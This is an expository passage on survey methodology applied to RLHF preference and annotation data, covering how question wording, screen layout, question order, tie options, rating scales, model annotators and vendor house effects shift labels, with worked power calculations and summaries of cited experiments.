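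The survey experiments closest to annotation asked people to rate texts. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports 12 split-ballot experiments in which Dutch readers judged a text with positive words (is it personal?), negative words (is it impersonal?) or a scale running from one to the other. Of 13 word pairs, five showed a difference between the positive and negative versions that held across the experiments. For example, readers rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when the question asked how impersonal it was. Clear/unclear and concise/wordy were among the eight pairs with no general effect. The paper also summarizes an earlier meta-analysis of "forbid" and "allow", which found a large average effect that varied greatly from study to study and sometimes reversed. A data collector therefore can't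 correct for wording by using a figure from someone else's experiment.

### What "helpful" can mean

"Helpful" has the same weakness as "welfare". In the example from Ghafouri and colleagues, "helpful" could mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Smith mentions earlier research in which people defined "confidence" in an institution as trust, capability, concern for the common good, or service to their own interests.

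Suppose a user who has just lost a job asks an AI model what to do. Answer A explains unemployment benefits in detail. Answer B acknowledges the shock and suggests one phone call to make today. A is more informative, while B is more supportive and easier to act on. Suppose also that a third of annotators take "helpful" to mean informative, a third supportive, and a third easy to act on, and that each person follows their reading 90% of the time. A then wins 37% of the comparisons (the average of 90%, 10% and 10%), and two random annotators disagree 46% of the time. If the developer instead asks which answer is more informative, everyone judges the same quality, so A wins 90% of the time and disagreement falls to 18%.

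Like Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines, the narrower question may have cleared up confusion or hidden a value, such as the belief that a person in distress needs comfort more than information. To find out which happened, a collector can ask annotators to compare the answers on each quality separately, then ask which quality should matter most for this user. If annotators agree on which answer is more informative and which is more supportive but disagree about which quality should come first, a better definition of "informative" won't resolve their disagreement.

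Some projects define "helpful" in their guidelines. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which collected feedback on models that handle both images and text, had annotators score helpfulness from 0 to 3 on the quality, clarity and completeness of the information. They were told to disregard safety and ethics, and an answer without depth or detail scored 0 whether or not it raised safety issues. An annotator who thinks that a careful refusal helps a user in danger cannot record that view in the helpfulness score. This removes one source of confusion, but the guideline also mentions how well a response meets "the user's needs", so two annotators could still disagree about whether a distressed user needs comfort.

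Ghafouri and colleagues treat such differences in interpretation as a failure of *measurement invariance*, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. They recommend interviews, or statistical tests of whether a question works differently across groups, because consistency checks alone can't detect the problem. Smith's comparison of correlations suggests a simple test, in which annotators also mark, for a sample of pairs, which answer is more informative, which is more supportive and which is easier to act on. If the "informative" choice predicts the "helpful" choice in one group and the "supportive" choice predicts it in another, the groups may be defining "helpful" differently or giving the qualities different weight.

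*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that current RLHF practice falls short of survey standards on construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. The evidence comes from a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents, so it covers what OpenAI discloses about its methods and can't show how much any particular wording changed the labels.

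### Changing the question in preference collection

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, though with a simple game instead of chatbot answers. Participants watched a vehicle move around a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. The researchers taught everyone these values before asking them to compare pairs of short paths. People who learned the values correctly therefore agreed on what the vehicle should achieve, which is rarely true of annotators comparing AI answers.

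Even with the points fixed, there are two sensible ways to compare paths. *Partial return* adds up the points earned along the path, while *regret* measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, while another makes three moves toward the goal and finds none. The first has −1 point and the second −3, so the first is better by partial return. But the second is better by regret, because the first is now six moves further from the goal than the second, and two coins don't make up for that.

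Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people toward one method or the other. They measured success by comparing how well each method predicted these people's choices with how well it predicted a control group's.

| What changed | People per group | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The screen displayed each path's score | 39 to 43 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
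| People learned the rule and practiced it | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| People learned the rule in one game, then judged another | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | No shift |
| Only the question changed | 9 | Small but significant (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly toward partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. Neither of the two new questions had a significant effect in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge a path by its expected outcome but instead moved them significantly toward regret.

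Training had stronger effects than a new question, but the trained groups also got a different question when they labeled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. At least two things may explain why people trained on regret didn't apply it in a new game. Regret is hard to calculate, and the people who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than those who had learned partial return. The control group's choices also already fit regret closely, which left less room for improvement. This result is a reason for labeling projects to test trained annotators on the actual task, since success on the training examples may not carry over.

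When the researchers trained reward functions on people's choices, data from both reworded questions in the original game led to near-optimal behavior more often than data from the control question. But data from people trained in partial return did worse than the control data, even though those people had followed the rule, so closer agreement with the instructions did not always produce better training data.

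These experiments are small, and the significance tests for the reworded questions compared individual choices, not people. With nine people per group, one or two unusual participants can supply a large share of the choices. The results also have limited relevance to chatbots because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, most RLHF for language models concerns a single response, where the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. The experiments still show that people who have the same information about what is valuable can give different preferences because the question or training changed.

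### What annotators believe about the model

Annotators also learn something from the instructions about the model they are training, and this can affect their choices. For example, suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better only if the car drives very well. Two annotators who make the same tradeoff between speed and safety may disagree about the route if only one expects the car to drive that well.

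Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned people to see a car driving safely, a car drifting across lanes and crashing, or neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of videos in which both cars drove legally, one faster and the other more cautiously. They recruited 259 people, and the final analysis included 46 in each group.

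People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the crash group was 31 percentage points more likely to be the one who favored caution more. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video.

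The explanation based on beliefs is plausible. In written comments collected after the introductory videos, people who saw the crash thought less of the car's abilities. But a crash could also make people more cautious about driving in general. Another weakness is that the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The video may have changed which answers people felt sure of, and if it did, the groups were no longer comparable on the remaining questions.

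What annotators believe about the purpose of the labels can also affect how they label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, in which people often changed their answers when they believed those answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system norms. An annotator might enjoy a sarcastic answer but reject it because it would hurt other users. Both reactions reflect the annotator's values, but the label records their preference as a trainer rather than as a user. If half the annotators know they are training a model and half think they are rating a finished product, their labels may differ for that reason alone. The instructions should state the purpose, and every version in a wording test should state it identically unless the collector wants to test the effect of the purpose itself.

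### Running a wording test

A collector can start by finding out how annotators read the draft. Rasinski suggested asking survey respondents to describe their thinking after they answer, and noted that other researchers had done this with some success. Survey researchers call these conversations *cognitive interviews*. For preference data, the interviewer might have an annotator judge a few pairs, then ask what "helpful" meant in each case, what kind of user they had in mind, which part of the instructions they based their choice on, and what change would have made the losing answer win. An annotator who answers "more detail" to the last question and one who answers "a kinder tone" are probably using different criteria. These interviews can reveal readings that the collector never considered. A dozen interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, and annotators may invent reasons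 for choices they made quickly.

The interviews show which phrases to vary. Some alternatives should keep the meaning the same, such as "Which answer is more helpful to the user?" and "Which answer helps the user more?" If these produce different results, the labels depend on phrasing that nobody meant to matter. Other alternatives should specify one reading of "helpful," such as "Which answer gives the user more of the information they need?" or "Which answer would make the user feel better supported?" These questions have different meanings, so a difference in results isn't a defect, and its size shows how much could depend on how "helpful" is interpreted. The collector should record which versions count as equivalent before seeing any labels. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterward that two questions with different results must have meant different things.

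Each group should get the same pairs in the same order, with the same answer scale and pay, so that only the wording differs. Each annotator should see only one version of the instructions, because the first version they see can influence how they read the second. The collector should therefore randomly assign versions to annotators rather than to individual pairs, and do so separately within each vendor, country or language to keep the groups balanced. Annotators with different versions shouldn't share a chat channel where supervisors explain the instructions.

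Attention checks should come before the versions diverge. Dandekar and colleagues applied theirs after people had watched the introductory videos, and any filter applied that late can remove different kinds of people from each group. If later exclusions are unavoidable, the collector should set the exclusion rules in advance and also report results for everyone assigned a version.

The simplest analysis compares averages, such as how often annotators choose the longer answer under each version of the instructions. But a wording might lead annotators to choose the longer answer more often on medical questions and less often on creative ones, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Comparing the versions within each type of question, with the types chosen beforehand, would reveal this.

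A wording can also change how much annotators differ from one another. Suppose the longer answer wins 50% of the time under both versions. Under the first, every annotator picks it half the time. Under the second, half the annotators pick it 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Pairwise disagreement is 50% in both cases, so an agreement statistic won't detect the change, but comparing annotators' individual rates will. If everyone labels 50 pairs, those rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points under the first version, all from chance, and about 30 points under the second. The second wording has split annotators into two groups, perhaps because it made them think about a real difference in taste or because it contains a word with two meanings, and the interviews can help determine which.

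### How many annotators the test needs

Suppose the collector wants to detect a change from 50% to 55% in how often the longer answer wins. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If every label is independent, the number needed for each version is approximately

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² = 1,568

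The 0.25 is the variance of a choice that is split evenly between two options, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The result is about 1,570 labels per version.

Labels from the same person aren't independent, though. Someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them repeatedly, so their fiftieth label adds less information than a first label from someone new. The *intraclass correlation* measures how similar one person's labels are compared with labels from different people. If each person provides m labels and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the collector has to multiply the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 labels per person and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the test needs about 5,400 labels per version, from 109 people.

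| Labels per person | Labels per version | People per version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,568 |
| 10 | 2,270 | 228 |
| 20 | 3,060 | 153 |
| 50 | 5,410 | 109 |
| 200 | 17,170 | 86 |

Additional labels from the same people soon stop helping. At a correlation of 0.05, no test with fewer than 79 people per version can reach the target, however many pairs each person judges. Recruiting and training people also costs money, so the cheapest design is usually in the middle of the table. If the correlation is 0.20 instead, the design with 50 labels per person needs many more people, 339 per version. A pilot can provide a rough estimate of the correlation.

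Large effects can be detected with far fewer people. Twenty people per version, each answering once, would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor." Nine people per version with 50 labels each can reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more, assuming the same correlation of 0.05. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a different measure, so this figure doesn't apply exactly to their experiment, but it shows why their null result for the "better decision-making" question is weak evidence that the wording made no difference.

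A collector who finds no significant difference should therefore report the range of effects that the data allow. In a test of the size calculated above, the margin of error on the difference between versions is about ±3.5 percentage points. If the observed difference is 1 point, the true difference could plausibly be between −2.5 and 4.5 points. The largest acceptable difference depends on how the labels will be used, and the collector should set it before running the test. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of pairs in the test. A change in wording that doesn't affect the labels for coding questions may still affect them when a user asks for advice after losing a job.

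## Choosing the screen layout and the answer format

Two annotators can answer the same question under different conditions. One may see it beside a second question, after a run of especially offensive items, or above answer buttons that don't include a tie. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and matching that judgment to an available answer. People often shorten this process by choosing the first acceptable answer, which survey researchers call *satisficing*. The screen layout can make such shortcuts easier, and the answer format can lack an option that matches the annotator's judgment.

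### One screen or several

A survey can ask people to tick every option that applies, or to answer yes or no to each option. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that the yes/no format collects better data because people consider each option separately, while eye-tracking studies show that people don't read everything in a tick-all list. But with the yes/no format, some people tend to say yes whatever the question is.

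Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether such choices affect annotation. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, then labeled up to 50 tweets. For each layout, three people labeled each of 3,000 tweets, which produced about 44,900 sets of labels in total.

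| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labels on one screen; tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

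The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them exaggerate the distinction. The order of the buttons may also have mattered, since hate speech came first. Kern and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they regret not including a version with the buttons reversed. They suspect the single screen is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

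Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. If differences between annotators account for 3% of the variation in labels, as the same group estimated in an earlier experiment, the margin of error on the gap between two layouts is about ±2 percentage points. The largest gaps, 7.4 points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech, are well above this margin. The 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two layouts with separate screens for each tweet is within it, although Kern and colleagues report that gap as significant. They chose tweets with varying levels of earlier disagreement, so an ordinary sample with more clear-cut cases might show smaller effects.

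Results for individual tweets are harder to interpret than averages. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet under each layout and compared the layouts using Krippendorff's alpha. For hate speech, alpha was only 0.48 to 0.60. These low values may overstate the effect of layout, because each majority label rests on three people, and another three might have given a different majority under the same layout.

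Agreement in the observed range can occur even when the layout makes no difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose the share of annotators who would call a tweet hateful is 5% for half of the tweets, 40% for another three-tenths, and 75% for the remaining fifth. If two groups of three annotators label every tweet using the same layout, their majority labels match on about 80% of the tweets, and alpha is about 0.51.

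A collector can check whether layout causes disagreement by giving the same layout to two separate groups of annotators. If those groups agree no better than groups with different layouts, the disagreement doesn't come from the layout. Kern and colleagues had no duplicate group, but their offensive-language results offer a partial substitute. Agreement (alpha) was 0.70 to 0.74 among the four layouts with separate screens, but 0.63 to 0.66 between each of those and the single-screen layout. Every comparison involved three people per tweet, so small groups alone don't explain the difference well.

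The trained models support the same conclusion. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, on the labels from each layout, and repeated the training ten times. For offensive language, the single-screen model's predictions had an alpha of 0.68 to 0.75 with those of the other models, which had 0.86 to 0.90 with one another. For hate speech, the predictions from all five layouts agreed fairly well (0.75 to 0.84), much better than the human majority labels did. Because a model learns from thousands of labels, it averages over individual annotators. The models' higher agreement therefore suggests that much of the low agreement in the human labels for hate speech came from having three people per tweet, though a model can also miss real layout effects that are specific to a few tweets.

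Accuracy differed only modestly between models trained on labels from different layouts. Kern and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, against test labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, the single-screen model scored 77.2% and the others 79.2% to 80.2%. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the single-screen model in the middle. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite the experiment as evidence that separate screens improve training data, but Kern and colleagues conclude that no layout was clearly best. Nobody knows the correct rate of hate speech labels, so a higher rate isn't evidence of accuracy.

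### The order of the questions

An earlier experiment shows how question order can combine with annotators' wish to finish quickly. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) studied hate speech labels from 1,007 Prolific annotators in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*. Each person labeled the same 20 tweets, so the experiment had many judgments per tweet but covered few tweets. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the other two.

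| Format | Hate speech | Offensive only | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One question: hate speech, offensive language or neither | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first; offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first; hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Survey respondents sometimes learn which answers bring follow-up questions and start to avoid those answers. In the second format, annotators are finished with a tweet once they answer "yes" to hate speech, and this format has the most tweets labeled as hate speech. The third format, where a "no" to offensive language is the answer that skips further questions, has the most tweets with neither label. Both results are consistent with annotators avoiding follow-up questions, although question order alone could also have produced them.

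Kern and colleagues asked both questions regardless of the first answer, so annotators could not save time by changing that answer. With separate screens for each tweet, reversing the order changed the results for offensive language by 0.3 points and for hate speech by 1.4. The two experiments used different tweets and people, but the contrast suggests that the follow-up rule mattered more than the order. A collector who wants several judgments on each item should ask every question regardless of earlier answers, or at least make every path through the questions equally long.

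### What annotators see before an item

In surveys, an unethical politician can make other politicians look better by comparison (a *contrast effect*) or make politicians in general look worse (an *assimilation effect*). In conference slides on the 20-tweet experiment, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) report what appears to be a contrast effect. Annotators labeled 51% of a middle group of tweets as hate speech when it followed less hateful tweets, but 33% when it followed more hateful ones. The researchers call this only "some evidence", and with 20 tweets the result could depend on a few of them.

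A similar effect may occur with less charged material. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after scoring several highly subjective ones in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order.

Randomizing the order prevents one sequence from shifting everyone's labels in the same direction, but it turns the order effect into disagreement between annotators. If half the annotators see the middle tweets after mild ones and half see them after hateful ones, with rates of 51% and 33% respectively, pairwise disagreement averages 47.1% within the two halves and is 48.7% in the pooled data. Even an 18-point order effect therefore adds only 1.6 points of disagreement, which would barely change an agreement statistic. Comparing the two halves' rates would reveal the effect, if the collector recorded the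 order in which each person saw the items.

Batches need the same care. If a vendor sends out all the most dangerous requests in one week, annotators may judge a mildly risky answer more leniently than they would in a mixed batch. An item's position within a batch can matter too. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a later experiment in which annotators became less likely to flag tweets as the task went on, possibly because they were tired or had grown used to the material.

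Extra steps in the task can also change the labels. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compares 60 people who went through an added elicitation step, intended to draw on their lived experience, with 44 who did not. The first group gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78), and its ratings were spread more evenly across the scale (entropy of 2.05 bits against 1.88). Some of the difference in entropy is probably an artifact, because about 20 people rated each item in the first group and 15 in the second, and measured entropy tends to be lower with fewer ratings. The rest may be diversity that the ordinary screen conceals or that the extra step created.

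Collectors of preference data should also randomize which response appears first. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a predecessor of the HelpSteer3 data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. People may favor what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Random placement would have ruled out the latter explanation.

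### Ratings or comparisons

Annotators can score each response separately or choose between two. Scores show how good a response is, while comparisons show only which is better. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two formats agree by collecting both for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences, so a response scored 5 beat one scored 4.

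Scores and direct comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. They gave opposite winners for 14.2%, and in the other 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Bansal and colleagues describe all of this disagreement as an inconsistency of about 60%, which makes reversals sound more common than they were. Scores produced more ties than direct comparisons did (40.8% against 30.9%), as one would expect, since two similar responses can easily get the same score on a seven-point scale.

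Some mismatch would occur even without a change of format. Within the comparison format, Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one worker's choices and the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, agreement between the two formats is 40.6% plus half of 45%, or about 63%, so changing the format hardly lowered agreement by this measure. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the comparison between formats used three people's combined judgments on each side, which should be steadier than one person's. The format may therefore have a real effect, but one much smaller than 60%. People don't always agree with themselves either, as the 68.0% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

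The workers' explanations suggest that, if the effect is real, it may arise because people judge a response against the request when scoring it, but against the other response when choosing between two. In one example, the people comparing responses preferred a dense answer because the other seemed dull, while the people scoring them marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

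Wang and colleagues had each annotator score two responses on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then compare them on a scale like the one in HelpSteer3. The preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness scores. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. This looks like a difference in precision, since two responses can both deserve a 3 even if one is slightly better.

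The correlation probably overstates how well the formats would agree if collected separately. Annotators compared the responses just after scoring them, and most people would avoid contradicting themselves so soon. Wang and colleagues also filtered out strong disagreements, as they later did for HelpSteer3. Bansal and colleagues' design avoids the first problem but used different people for each format. A better test would randomly assign people to score or compare, then have most of them return later to use the other format. The rest would repeat the same format as a baseline.

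The format matters for evaluation as well as training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, and measured how often the pick beat a response from an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings model and to 45.1% with the comparison model. When people scored the responses separately, the two models gave nearly equal gains, of about 5 and 4 points. Comparison data would therefore look clearly better only to a developer who tested with comparisons.

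The choice of format may matter less when the data are better matched. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models give the better of two responses a higher score, Wang and colleagues' best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0%, and their best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%. Combining the two formats raised the score to 94.1%.

### How many points the scale has

The range of a scale can affect people's answers. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues found in the 1980s that people reported watching more television when the answer options went up to more hours, apparently because they took the middle options to be typical. By the same logic, an annotator might rate a rude answer as less harmful on a scale that ends at "could cause deaths" than on one that ends at "very offensive".

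The number of points on the scale also matters, because a short scale forces different responses into the same category and a long one gives annotators more room to develop personal scoring habits. Suppose one annotator gives two responses 6 and 5 out of 7, and a stricter one gives them 4 and 3. Both prefer the first response, but if their raw scores are pooled, they seem to disagree about quality. Converting each person's scores into a preference before pooling removes the difference in strictness, but it also discards evidence that one of them may consider both responses poor.

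*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of the number of points on a rating scale. People scored the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The rubric and interface stayed the same, and the items appeared in a new random order each time. Human and model scores matched best on the 0 to 5 scale. This supports using that scale to compare people with models, but it doesn't show that the scale reflects what people think more accurately. Since people can change their minds in a week, a collector who copies this design should have some of them repeat the same scale.

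### Offering a tie or "no opinion"

Schuman and Presser found that many more people say they have no opinion when a question explicitly offers that answer. Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer it. According to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, one side argues that "don't know" gives people an easy way to avoid thinking, and the other argues that forcing people without an opinion to answer produces worse data.

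Annotators seem to use "don't know" rarely. Beck and colleagues offered it to half of their annotators, and fewer than 3% chose it, with no effect on the overall distribution of labels. That result may not extend to ties, because "equal" is a judgment about the two responses rather than a statement that the annotator can't judge. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 30.9% of the combined human comparisons came out as "equal".

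The instructions can make a tie button nearly useless. The guidelines in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) tell annotators to use the tie option "very, very rarely". In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators compared pairs of tutoring dialogues on four qualities and were told to answer "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first five annotators listed used it 5 times in 600 judgments. These tasks differ from Bansal and colleagues' in many ways, but 5 in 600 is not a reliable measure of how often the annotators found the dialogues equally good.

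Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to discourage neutral answers and make annotators look harder for small differences. The harm this does depends on how the labels are processed afterward. Suppose annotators see no difference between two responses, and each calls one "slightly better" at random. Three annotators will all pick the same response 25% of the time. But Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar of up to five judgments. With four annotators, the chance that at least three agree is 62.5%. With five it is 100%, because at least three of the five must pick the same response. A pair that annotators can't tell apart could then enter the dataset as a unanimous slight preference.

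How often this happened is unknown. In 22% of the pairs, the retained judgments averaged to zero, and Wang and colleagues excluded those pairs from training. Selection and filtering raised the weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of that increase may come from removing careless answers, but the example shows that agreement would also rise if annotators were guessing.

A collector can avoid the problem by offering separate buttons for "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't judge", without discouraging their use. To check whether people use "equally good" as a shortcut, the collector can randomly withhold it from some annotators. If the choices these annotators make instead split evenly and change when they see the same pair again, people were using the button because they were indifferent. If those choices consistently favor the same responses, people were using it despite having weak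 preferences.

### Replacing annotators with models

Language models don't get bored or try to save clicks, so a developer might hope to avoid layout effects by having a model do the labeling. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, labeled every tweet three times under each of 12 designs. The designs varied whether the models judged hate speech and offensive language separately or together (in either order), whether they received one tweet or six at a time, and whether they gave a confidence score with their labels.

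When the same model repeated the same design, its labels agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between different designs, the median fell to 0.76. The repeated runs provide a baseline that Kern and colleagues' experiment lacked, so random variation between runs can't explain the drop. If anything, the drop understates the effect of the design, because Reiter and colleagues compared designs using the majority label from three runs, which is steadier than a single run.

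The estimated share of hate speech in the same tweets ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. For offensive language, a standard calculation based only on the number of tweets gives a margin of error of ±1.5 percentage points. Including variation between runs and designs increases it to ±11.1 points, and also including the choice of model increases it to ±12.8. Labeling more tweets with one model and one design would reduce only the ±1.5-point margin.

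People were less sensitive to the layout than the models. Across the five human layouts, the standard deviation of the estimated rate was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Across the six model designs without confidence scores, which are the fairest comparison, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points. The human and model designs still differed, since only the models received tweets in groups of six.

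Testing a layout on people also doesn't show how it will affect a model. Presenting the two labels together lowered the rate of offensive language labels by about 6 points among people but raised it by about 2.7 points among models. Grouping six tweets together increased hate speech labels for three models and decreased them for four, so there is no standard correction.

Replacing people with one model and one prompt can make the problem harder to notice. When annotators work under several layouts, or react differently to one, their labels vary, and someone may investigate. If a model gives almost the same labels every time, there is no variation to investigate, even though a different and equally sensible prompt would have changed many of them. Models' preference labels also change with the answer format. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's ratings disagreed with its comparisons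 for half of the pairs in a small test, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so for 58% of a much larger set.

Asking a model how confident it is helps only partly. The request raised the rate of offensive-language labels by 2.3 points, and grouping tweets lowered the models' stated confidence in those labels by 6.6 points. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence can't replace a comparison of designs. Their data suggest that low confidence can still help locate fragile labels. GPT-5.4 had a 93% chance of being less confident about a tweet whose offensive-language label changed between designs than about one whose label didn't. But low confidence doesn't show which way the overall rate would move under another design.

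Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same model and items, and repeating the comparison for every model being considered. Their experiment covered only hate speech and offensive language, kept the wording constant, and included no Claude or Gemini models, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Using one design throughout makes comparisons between groups or periods safer, as long as the design shifts the results for all of them by the same amount.

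## Separating vendor effects from differences between populations

A developer can give two vendors the same wording and screen and still get different labels, because each vendor recruits, trains, pays and checks annotators in its own way. Pollsters have the same problem. They use the term *house effect* for a consistent difference between the results of polling organizations, or houses, that measure the same thing. If two vendors hire in different countries, a house effect can easily be mistaken for a national difference in values.

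### House effects in surveys

Smith (1978), in *In Search of House Effects*, looked for cases in which two American survey organizations had asked the same question at about the same time. Of 33 direct comparisons between surveys no more than five months apart, 10 showed a statistically significant difference. Some of these had other explanations. In December 1973, the polling firm Roper found support for more environmental spending 13 points lower than the General Social Survey found three months later, but Roper's survey took place during the oil embargo. Reports of how people had voted in 1968 also differed, probably because one survey named Nixon first and the other named Humphrey first. Smith concluded that house effects were not a large or systemic problem. The clearest was that Roper recorded more "don't know" answers.

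*House Effects* (Smith, 1981), an early version of a 1982 journal article, reports a planned comparison of the 1980 General Social Survey with the University of Michigan's election study. Both surveys asked 17 questions in identical words, and the answers differed significantly on 16. Michigan recorded more "don't know" and "haven't thought about it" answers on every question. Smith attributes this to the interviewers' instructions, since Michigan encouraged people to admit that they had no opinion. With those answers excluded, 10 of the 17 differences remained significant, and most of them were smaller.

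The survey house with fewer "don't know" answers also recorded more varied opinions on the six policy questions. Smith suggests that people with no opinion may have answered at random when nobody encouraged them to say "don't know", but couldn't confirm this. A vendor that discourages "can't judge" answers could produce apparent preference diversity in the same way.

Correlations between answers and demographics varied less between the two survey organizations than the answers themselves did. Smith compared 33 correlations between spending attitudes and sex, race or region, and none differed significantly between the organizations. If annotation works similarly, comparing two groups within one vendor's data is safer than comparing annotators from different vendors.

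### Why a house effect needs an outside benchmark

Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, analyzed 66 polls that five organizations published before Australia's 2004 election. The polls put the governing Coalition's share of the vote against Labor anywhere from 42% to 54%, a wider range than in the 22 actual elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between organizations accounted for 41% of the variation. Jackman's model treats each poll as a sum:

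poll result = true opinion that day + house effect + sampling error

True opinion moves by a small random step each day, each organization's house effect stays fixed, and the likely size of the sampling error depends on how many people the organization interviewed.

Polls alone can't determine both true opinion and the house effects. If we raise true opinion by 3 points on every day and lower every house effect by 3 points, the model predicts the same polls. The polls can therefore show that one organization runs 5 points above another, but not which is closer to the truth. Jackman resolved this by requiring true opinion on election day to equal the actual result, 52.74%. Reward scores have the same ambiguity, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences.

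The table shows each organization's estimated house effect in percentage points. The last column subtracts Jackman's average of −2.8 from each estimate, which gives the house effects we would infer without an election result if we assumed that they average zero.

| Organization | Method | Measured against the election | Assuming an average of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galaxy | Telephone | +0.1 | +2.9 |
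| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| Roy Morgan | Mostly face to face | −4.9 | −2.1 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Internet, self-selected | −5.7 | −2.9 |

The gap between any two organizations is the same in both columns. But the assumption makes Newspoll look nearly perfect and makes Galaxy, which was almost exactly right, look as biased as the Internet poll. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) lists making this assumption as one of four ways to estimate house effects and warns that it can fail when all the polls miss in the same direction. Another option is to use each pollster's record in past elections.

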